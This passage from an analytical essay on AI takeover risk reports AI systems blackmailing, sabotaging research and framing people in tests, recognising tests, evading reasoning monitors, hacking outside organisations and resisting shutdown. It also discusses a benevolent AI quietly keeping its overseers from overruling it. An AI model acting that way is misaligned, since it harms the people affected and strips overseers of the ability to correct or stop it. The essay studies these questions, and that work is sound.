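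Soares accepted much of this. He thought people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would care in precisely that way. It could satisfy a vague concern for humanity by keeping a few hundred people in a reserve, or by storing everyone's genes. It could also grant people's wishes without checking whether the wishes would hurt them. Each of these would take few resources, and an AI that cared about something slightly different from what we hope for might prefer it.

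The arithmetic also depends on how much energy the AI controls. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, which is 450 times a trillionth. An AI that controlled only the Sun and would give up only a trillionth of its energy would therefore not leave us our sunlight. If it controlled 450 similar stars, a trillionth of their combined energy would just equal the sunlight Earth receives. A very slight concern for us might therefore be enough in the long run but not at the start, when the AI has only one star.

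Cows are not an encouraging example either. People care about them slightly and kill hundreds of millions of them every year. Christiano's explanation is that we kill cows when it meaningfully helps us, but killing people might meaningfully help an AI during a takeover. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but by his own estimate the risk is still enormous.

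### What training has achieved

The best evidence about whether developers can instil good values comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They started from models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, three of which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
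|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

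The last result is the most striking, because training the AI to advise people facing a dilemma also improved its behaviour in tests where it faced the dilemma itself and had to act. This took about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of examples. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice made a large difference. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the company's constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

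In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of the stories were related to blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining how the AI stayed calm or set limits. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted after further training by reward, which might have reduced it.

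Kutasov and colleagues think that the original models misbehaved because Anthropic had trained them for safety almost entirely in conversation. In their view, when a model had tools and could act, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from human writing, including much science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Human writing therefore gives a model villains to imitate as well as an understanding of morality, which complicates the hope that learning from us will make AI kind.

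The same experiments give reasons for caution. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, the two models would have looked equally safe. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. This suggests a model can learn the facts about a good character without fully adopting it.

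### Doubts about how far the training reaches

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training had narrow effects, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that their successes are not yet typical.

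The training material may also be unsafe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and co-authors told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a safety screen. Claude could practise against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Claude was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it would sabotage other models on its own initiative. But Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write the advice and used AI-written stories to improve the models' values. A misaligned model writing such material might be able to pass its goals to its successors in text that looked harmless.

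Tests become less informative if the model can recognise them. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI described more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

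Suppose a new model is equally likely to be well disposed or badly disposed, and a well-disposed model always passes a certain test. If a badly disposed model would pass 35% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is well disposed to about 74%. If a badly disposed model can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 51%. The same good score can therefore be much weaker evidence for a more capable model, which may be better at recognising tests.

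### The break-ins of 2026

Some of the clearest failures have happened outside fictional scenarios. In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model it was still testing. Veiga reports that OpenAI called this a "significant security incident". Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

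People had disabled some guardrails in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, so the break-ins don't show how often the companies' ordinary products would do the same. If people had removed only outside controls, such as filters on what the models could do, then the models' own values failed to stop the break-ins. If people had also weakened the training that makes a model refuse to hack, the break-ins are weaker evidence about the character of the normal versions.

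A model could break into another organisation without wishing anyone harm. It might not have realised that it had left the test, a mistake that better models should make less often. Or it might have known and carried on because it wasn't concerned about the intrusion, and that lack of concern would be more dangerous in a more able model. The argument that AI would cause human extinction doesn't require hostility, so indifference to other people's property is closer to what MIRI fears than it may look.

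### What present models can tell us about a superintelligence

Optimists can point out that training a model on 3 million tokens of good advice changed how it acted in situations quite unlike that training. If goals were as hard to influence as MIRI suggests, this should have been very difficult. People who share MIRI's view can answer that Anthropic's earlier safety training had failed to prevent the problem, and that the company still doesn't fully understand why the best remedies work. They can also say that the experiments measured behaviour, and a model might behave better without coming to care about anyone.

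The optimists explain these particular results better. A model that had only learned to avoid blackmail probably would not improve on a broad range of other tests, and the older models misbehaved openly enough that they were probably not hiding their intentions very carefully. But this explanation gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests, so the same experiment on a superintelligence would be much less convincing.

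Passing a test also can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a million similar situations, that would mean about 3,000 failures. Society can survive 3,000 blackmail attempts by a chatbot, but might not survive a single takeover attempt by a superintelligence. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the model will later face. No present model has been in a position to overpower humanity, so no trial has tested how a model would behave in one.

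Kutasov and colleagues used the new methods on every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow. They say that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem", and that their checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. The evidence would be better if developers could predict how a new model would behave in unfamiliar situations, and if their predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable. It would also help if researchers could identify a model's goals from its internal workings, so that they didn't have to rely on how it behaves when it may know that people are watching.

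## Whether most goals lead to seeking power over humans

If developers can't check what goals a superintelligence has, the risk depends heavily on how many of its possible goals would make it dangerous. People who argue that it would cause human extinction assume that nearly all of them would, because power over people would help it achieve nearly any goal. Several researchers have tried to prove this premise, and others have argued that the proofs fall short.

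### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's five means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play once it was off. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, he added that the robot would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". He called such tendencies drives and expected them in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In a later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument, although some people at his lectures had angrily disputed it.

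Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests a craving. People can pursue something without craving it, as most do when they fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble. His thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He lists five such means: survival, resources, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence and better technology.

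A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these incentives. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. An agent that cared about only one small region of space could still gather resources from everywhere else to defend that region.

But Bostrom also gave reasons why an agent might not seek more intelligence or resources. Intelligence takes time and energy, and some animals do better without it. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. Extra resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that lacks efficient technology, and an agent with equally strong rivals may find that its rivals have already taken everything. Bostrom thought the incentives would be especially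 strong for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future without serious opposition.

### What Turner's theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. Its model has a fixed set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. These rewards define the agent's goal, and the agent always acts to get the most reward.

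Suppose an engineer is about to switch off a robot. If the robot lets her, it stays off for good. If it stops her, it can go on to guard a warehouse, sort parcels or water a garden. If we know nothing about the robot's preferences, each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers staying on is three in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100. The robot can prefer staying on without fearing death, because being off is one outcome among many and few randomly chosen goals rank it highest.

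Turner and colleagues proved their theorem without assuming how likely each goal is. They started with any goal and considered every way to rearrange its scores among the outcomes. If a goal gives the four outcomes scores of 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 possible arrangements. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. In the more complicated environments that the theorem covers, it guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues use "most" goals to mean most of these rearrangements, which may be very different from most of the goals that developers would give a machine.

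"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off has only one possible outcome, so its expected score is 0.5. The expected score rises to 0.75 if the robot can choose the best of three outcomes, and to 0.99 if it can choose the best of 99.

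The result depends little on whether the goal is sensible, as the video game Pac-Man shows. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the final screen never changes. A player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most possible scoring rules therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual points system.

The theorem relies on three main assumptions:

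- **Random goals.** It counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, but developers try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues accept this, though they think it may be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.
- **An agent that maximises reward perfectly.** Trained systems rarely do. For the result about shutdown, the agent must also be extremely patient, caring only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
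- **A known, finite set of states.** The agent always knows which state it is in, whereas a real system sees only part of its surroundings.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that most arguments for convergence assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Evolved agents such as humans don't have one goal that determines everything else they want. AI systems may not either, especially if they learn from human writing. But companies also reward them for finishing long tasks, which could make them more single-minded.

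Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Clark describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals consistent with an agent's training. They argued that an agent with such a goal would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Limiting the goals this way is closer to how developers make AI, but the argument is mathematical, not experimental.

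The theorem also does not show that an agent that avoids shutdown would harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when, or even whether, seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

### From useful power to human disempowerment

Thorstad argues that people often run together three different claims:

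- Power would help with most goals.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

The case for extinction depends on the claim that AI would seek to disempower humans, but many arguments establish only that power would be useful to it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does seek some money, such as his monthly pay, but very few people would rob a bank to get more, and even fewer want to rule the world.

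Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, because it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. AI systems might likewise want power, but not enough to kill everyone for it.

These examples show that the inference fails, but they rely on agents that care about the people they could harm. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would not care about them. Thorstad replies that an AI could be misaligned and still care about people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to be dangerous.

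Suppose taking power would gain an AI 100 points toward its other goals, but it counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000, as a well-aligned AI would. It would leave people in charge. An AI that counted the loss as only 50 would take power because it cared too little about people. An AI that counted the full loss of 1,000 would also take power if it could gain 5,000, because its other goals would outweigh its concern for people. An AI could therefore care about us sincerely and still be dangerous if it wanted something else without limit.

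Thorstad doubts that ordinary training failures would go this far. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that a system with broad knowledge of human affairs would be much less likely to make such a mistake. However, some models in Anthropic's blackmail tests recognised the moral objection to their plan and went ahead anyway. The keys example also suggests that training failures tend to produce distorted versions of the intended goal rather than random goals. The danger then depends on how harmful the distortions are, which we can't learn from Turner's theorem.

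### Thorstad's objections to counting goals

Thorstad has two objections to the way Turner's theorem counts goals. In one, he replaces shutdown with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. In the robot example, suppose Dreamland contains 97 states and staying in the world still leads to three outcomes. By the same counting, the robot would enter Dreamland 97 times in 100, and developers would have an easy way to make it safe.

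The natural reply is that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, so Dreamland is really one outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but says it undermines the original counting too. If 97 states can amount to one outcome, we can't learn much from the fact that the model represents shutdown as one state. He is right that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone could defend the theorem by pointing out that guarding a warehouse and watering a garden differ in ways that matter for many real goals. But this defence relies on a judgement about which goals are realistic, and the theorem was meant to work without one.

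The other objection is that an agent could not easily have had just any arrangement of values. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He assigns a value of 1 to helping her, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. Of the 24 ways to arrange these values, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same three-quarters that favoured staying on in the robot example. But this does not mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn from it made some values far more likely than others.

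Training also makes some goals more likely than others, so the fraction of rearrangements that favour power isn't the probability that an AI will seek it. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity. This is more doubtful because, as Dung points out, moral knowledge needn't motivate an agent. Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing also assumes that training an AI instils values about as reliably as raising a child does.

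### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat a superintelligence's desires as randomly drawn. He still finds that most of Bostrom's thesis doesn't follow.

Gallow first argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

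He then considers an agent called Sia and assigns at random how much she wants each possible outcome. In any single choice between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to seize enormous resources. Gallow lets Sia care about both the outcome and how she reaches it. For example, if she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop in order to conquer the world.

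Even so, Gallow finds three biases. The first is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The second is that, in many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because an agent with different desires would often make choices that she now dislikes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the common explanation for this second bias and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. But an agent could still have a strong incentive to preserve its goals, even if rationality doesn't require it.

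The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days and ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she takes the first only one time in ten, because she usually wants a later prize more. This is very close to Turner's result about staying on.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to play than not. A preference for having choices needn't make her hostile to people either, because other people create many of the choices we face.

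He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to do either.

Gallow's model of random goals is unrealistic because it treats the appeal of each possible world as independent of the others. We can't infer from how much an agent wants a world with 100 paperclips how much it wants one with 101. Real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. An agent that wants paperclips will generally want more of them, and steel and electricity will help it make them, so resources are more useful than Gallow's model suggests. But this correction relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, which supports his conclusion that we need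 evidence about the desires AI systems are likely to have.

### Power as a range of options

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof of the premise, but thinks it contains an important truth. He describes an agent's situation with a decision tree. The agent chooses at some branches, chance determines what happens at others, and every path ends in an outcome. Each strategy gives the agent some probability of reaching each outcome, and decision theorists call this set of probabilities a lottery. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

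He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He also assumes that we know nothing about the agent's preferences except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One offers tea or coffee, and the other offers tea, coffee or juice. If the agent likes juice best, it takes the second door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it picks one at random. If each drink is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the second door two times in three (1/3 plus half of 2/3). Tarsney proves more generally that when one option includes everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger option. If the larger option also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the smaller one, whatever its goals, the agent is practically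 certain to choose it.

This supports several of the means on Bostrom's list. Survival rarely takes options away, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information doesn't take options away either, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to improving an agent's chances whatever it wants, although Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

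Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney shows that we can sometimes compare the resulting sets of options by size, even when they contain different outcomes. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An easy-to-please agent considers nine of the outcomes good, while a hard-to-please agent considers only one good.

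| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and the other prefers the boost. We can't say which option would give an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a good chance of getting it.

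Even then, an agent might not think a takeover worth the risk. Suppose success would bring absolute power and failure would bring a bad outcome. The agent that is hard to please has a 25% chance of a good outcome with the boost, so it would attempt any takeover with a better than 25% chance of success. The agent that is easy to please can already guarantee a good outcome with the veto, so it has nothing to gain from a takeover. How easily a superintelligence could satisfy its goals may therefore matter as much as how powerful it could become.

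In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can have power without others having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people and an AI want different things and neither will give way, the AI can be sure of getting what it wants only if people can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean disempowering others. He also notes that an AI might be directly averse to seeking power, and that this aversion could outweigh the usefulness of power.

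### Why a benevolent agent might still weaken human control

Clark tries to avoid the problem of random goals with an argument that applies to any goal that takes time to achieve. If people can stop an agent or change its goal, and the agent is sure that its goal is right and that it is pursuing it well, it can only see their intervention as a loss. Other things being equal, it would do better if they were less likely to intervene.

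Whether the agent acts on this incentive depends on what doing so would put at risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an intervention that would ruin the agent's project, and the agent could reduce that to 1% by making people depend on it. This would be worthwhile if the effort itself added one percentage point to the risk of failure, but not if it added ten. Clark accepts that the argument shows only that the agent has an incentive, not that it will act on it. The agent might also find that obeying people is the easiest way to stop them from intervening.

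The incentive remains even if the agent's goal is human welfare. Such an agent would have no reason to exterminate the people it wants to help, but it could still gain by manipulating the few who can overrule it. Suppose 1,000 people oversee an AI that serves eight billion. If the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, even destroying the overseers' entire welfare would reduce the total by only one part in eight million. It might therefore leave the overseers' formal right to overrule it in place while making sure they never used it.

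But this depends on the agent being certain about its goals. If it thinks people might notice its mistakes, it has a reason to keep them able to intervene. An AI that remained suitably uncertain about its goals could be much safer than one with slightly better goals and no doubts. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such certainty would be in real systems. If it were common, good intentions alone wouldn't protect people from subordination.

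### Whether superintelligence is the special case

A superintelligence with no serious rivals would come much closer to absolute power than any person or company ever has, and Bostrom expected the incentives to seek power to be strongest in this case. Gallow warns against discounting the drawbacks of seeking power on the grounds that a superintelligence could take it with little effort or risk. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks would be small means assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

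Gallow's warning applies to some drawbacks of seeking power more than others. Spending time and energy and risking failure would hinder almost any goal, but greater ability reduces all three. A superintelligence that wanted to calculate pi might interrupt its work for only a moment to gain vastly more computing power. If it also cared about the people it would harm, greater ability wouldn't weaken that concern.

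A superintelligent system wouldn't necessarily have a chance at absolute power, however. If several systems were equally capable, a takeover might be as risky for each of them as a world war is for a country. Tarsney thinks we could infer relatively little about AI from convergence in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. A system with easily satisfied goals might also have little to gain from a takeover.

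Power would help with most goals, and Tarsney's results make it reasonable to expect that most agents with random goals would take near-absolute power if they could get it easily. But no theorem shows that a superintelligence would care too little about people to leave them in charge. That depends on how well developers can shape its goals, and MIRI and its critics disagree about how hard that is. Convergence explains why failing to shape those goals could be catastrophic, but not how likely failure is. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

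Human restraint is only somewhat reassuring in this case. Thorstad can be confident that he wouldn't rob a bank, because many people have had the opportunity and turned it down. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world quickly, with little effort and without fear of failure, so we have no record of how often even decent people would refuse.

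## Whether humans could regain control once AI is ahead

A superintelligence that sought power would be much less dangerous if people could still correct it once it existed. MIRI and others doubt that they could, and conclude that only action taken before then can work. That conclusion holds only if AI pulls ahead of people too fast for anyone to correct the systems along the way, and people cannot confine or switch off an existing superintelligence. If AI pulled ahead over twenty years, people could fix each generation before building the next. Even after a sudden leap, people could recover if the superintelligence stayed confined or obeyed its off switch.

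### How AI could speed up its own improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine better than people at designing machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

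Economists compare these two effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI ability doubles each time total research effort doubles. Research effort includes both the researchers and the computing they use. Ability counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful research.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so each doubling of ability also doubles research effort. If *r* is 2, effort has to grow by a factor of only 1.41 for the next doubling of ability to take as long as the last. Since effort doubles, the next doubling of ability takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. If *r* is 0.8, effort would have to grow by a factor of 2.38, so the next doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

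The formula comes from a standard equation for technological progress, in which the growth rate of ability *A* is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β. *R* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this equation and defines *r* as λ/β. The figures above use λ = 1, so doubling research effort at any moment doubles the speed of progress. If λ is smaller, the doublings speed up or slow down more gradually.

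Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. The table assumes that the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and it covers ten doublings, which increase that ability about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 4 months |
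| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 16 days |

When *r* is 2, the formula predicts infinite ability after about 41 months. Infinite ability is impossible, so *r* must fall eventually, and the important question is how far AI gets before then. For comparison, the European Union's AI law took about 40 months to go from first proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

### Current estimates of *r*

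Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1. They assume that AI software became three times as efficient each year, so developers needed a third as much computing to reach a given level of ability. Research staff and chips also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency doubled about once for each doubling of effort. But they also list estimates that efficiency grew 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and 10 times a year for AI development as a whole. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 0.8 or 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the available data which row of the table applies.

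The historical figures may also be too high for this purpose. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, they come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly, and some discoveries are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* found the evidence inconclusive but considered explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for.

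While people still do part of the research, *r* alone can't predict what will happen, which also depends heavily on how much improvements in AI raise total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

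Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little measurable help. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if they weren't exaggerating, that is a productivity gain of only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was getting stronger but wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

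### Whether bottlenecks would slow it down

Suppose a research project takes ten days of thinking and then ten days of running experiments on chips. An AI that could do all the thinking in a minute would still need ten days for the experiments, so the project would go only twice as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the possibility of an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can replace them easily, an explosion with a fixed stock of chips looks possible. If it can't, the chips limit research effort however clever the AI gets, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments have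 been inconclusive.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models growth as depending on the slower of two processes, the increase in how much AI work a given set of chips can do and the decrease in the share of research that only humans can do. If AI could never learn to choose promising projects, for example, each additional copy of it would help less than the last.

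Some gains also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, so better code could at most double its speed. AI might therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when it has used up gains of this kind.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the broadest case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that people who expect self-improving AI to quickly become far more intelligent than humans rely on growth assumptions they haven't supported. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips and energy have physical limits. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. In chess, for instance, steady gains in programs' ratings have required exponential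 increases in computing power.

The point about ideas is weaker than it looks, because ideas can get much harder to find and still leave *r* well above 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times in the same period, so by this measure *r* was about 5.

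Thorstad's point about chess is harder to answer. If each step up in intelligence requires multiplying efficiency by a far larger factor than the last, software could improve explosively while intelligence rose slowly. Cunningham and colleagues find that scores on the Epoch index have risen by roughly equal amounts each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, but nobody knows how many points separate the best human scientists from a superintelligence. Thorstad was also right in 2024 that believers had little direct evidence, though they have more now.

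### What METR and OpenAI measured

METR measures AI ability partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

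The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours might be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

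Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

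Companies have been adding staff and chips, so a steady doubling time doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress. To find out whether it is, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

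*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain it. If METR's estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

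OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

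Those rates are impressive for single tasks but far too low for whole projects. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would finish a project of five such tasks unaided only about 2% of the time. Today people catch the failures and start again, which is one reason the research still needs them. At 90% per task, the agent would finish 59% of such projects. A seemingly modest rise in reliability could therefore remove people from much of the work quite suddenly.

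### Whether the lead would open too fast

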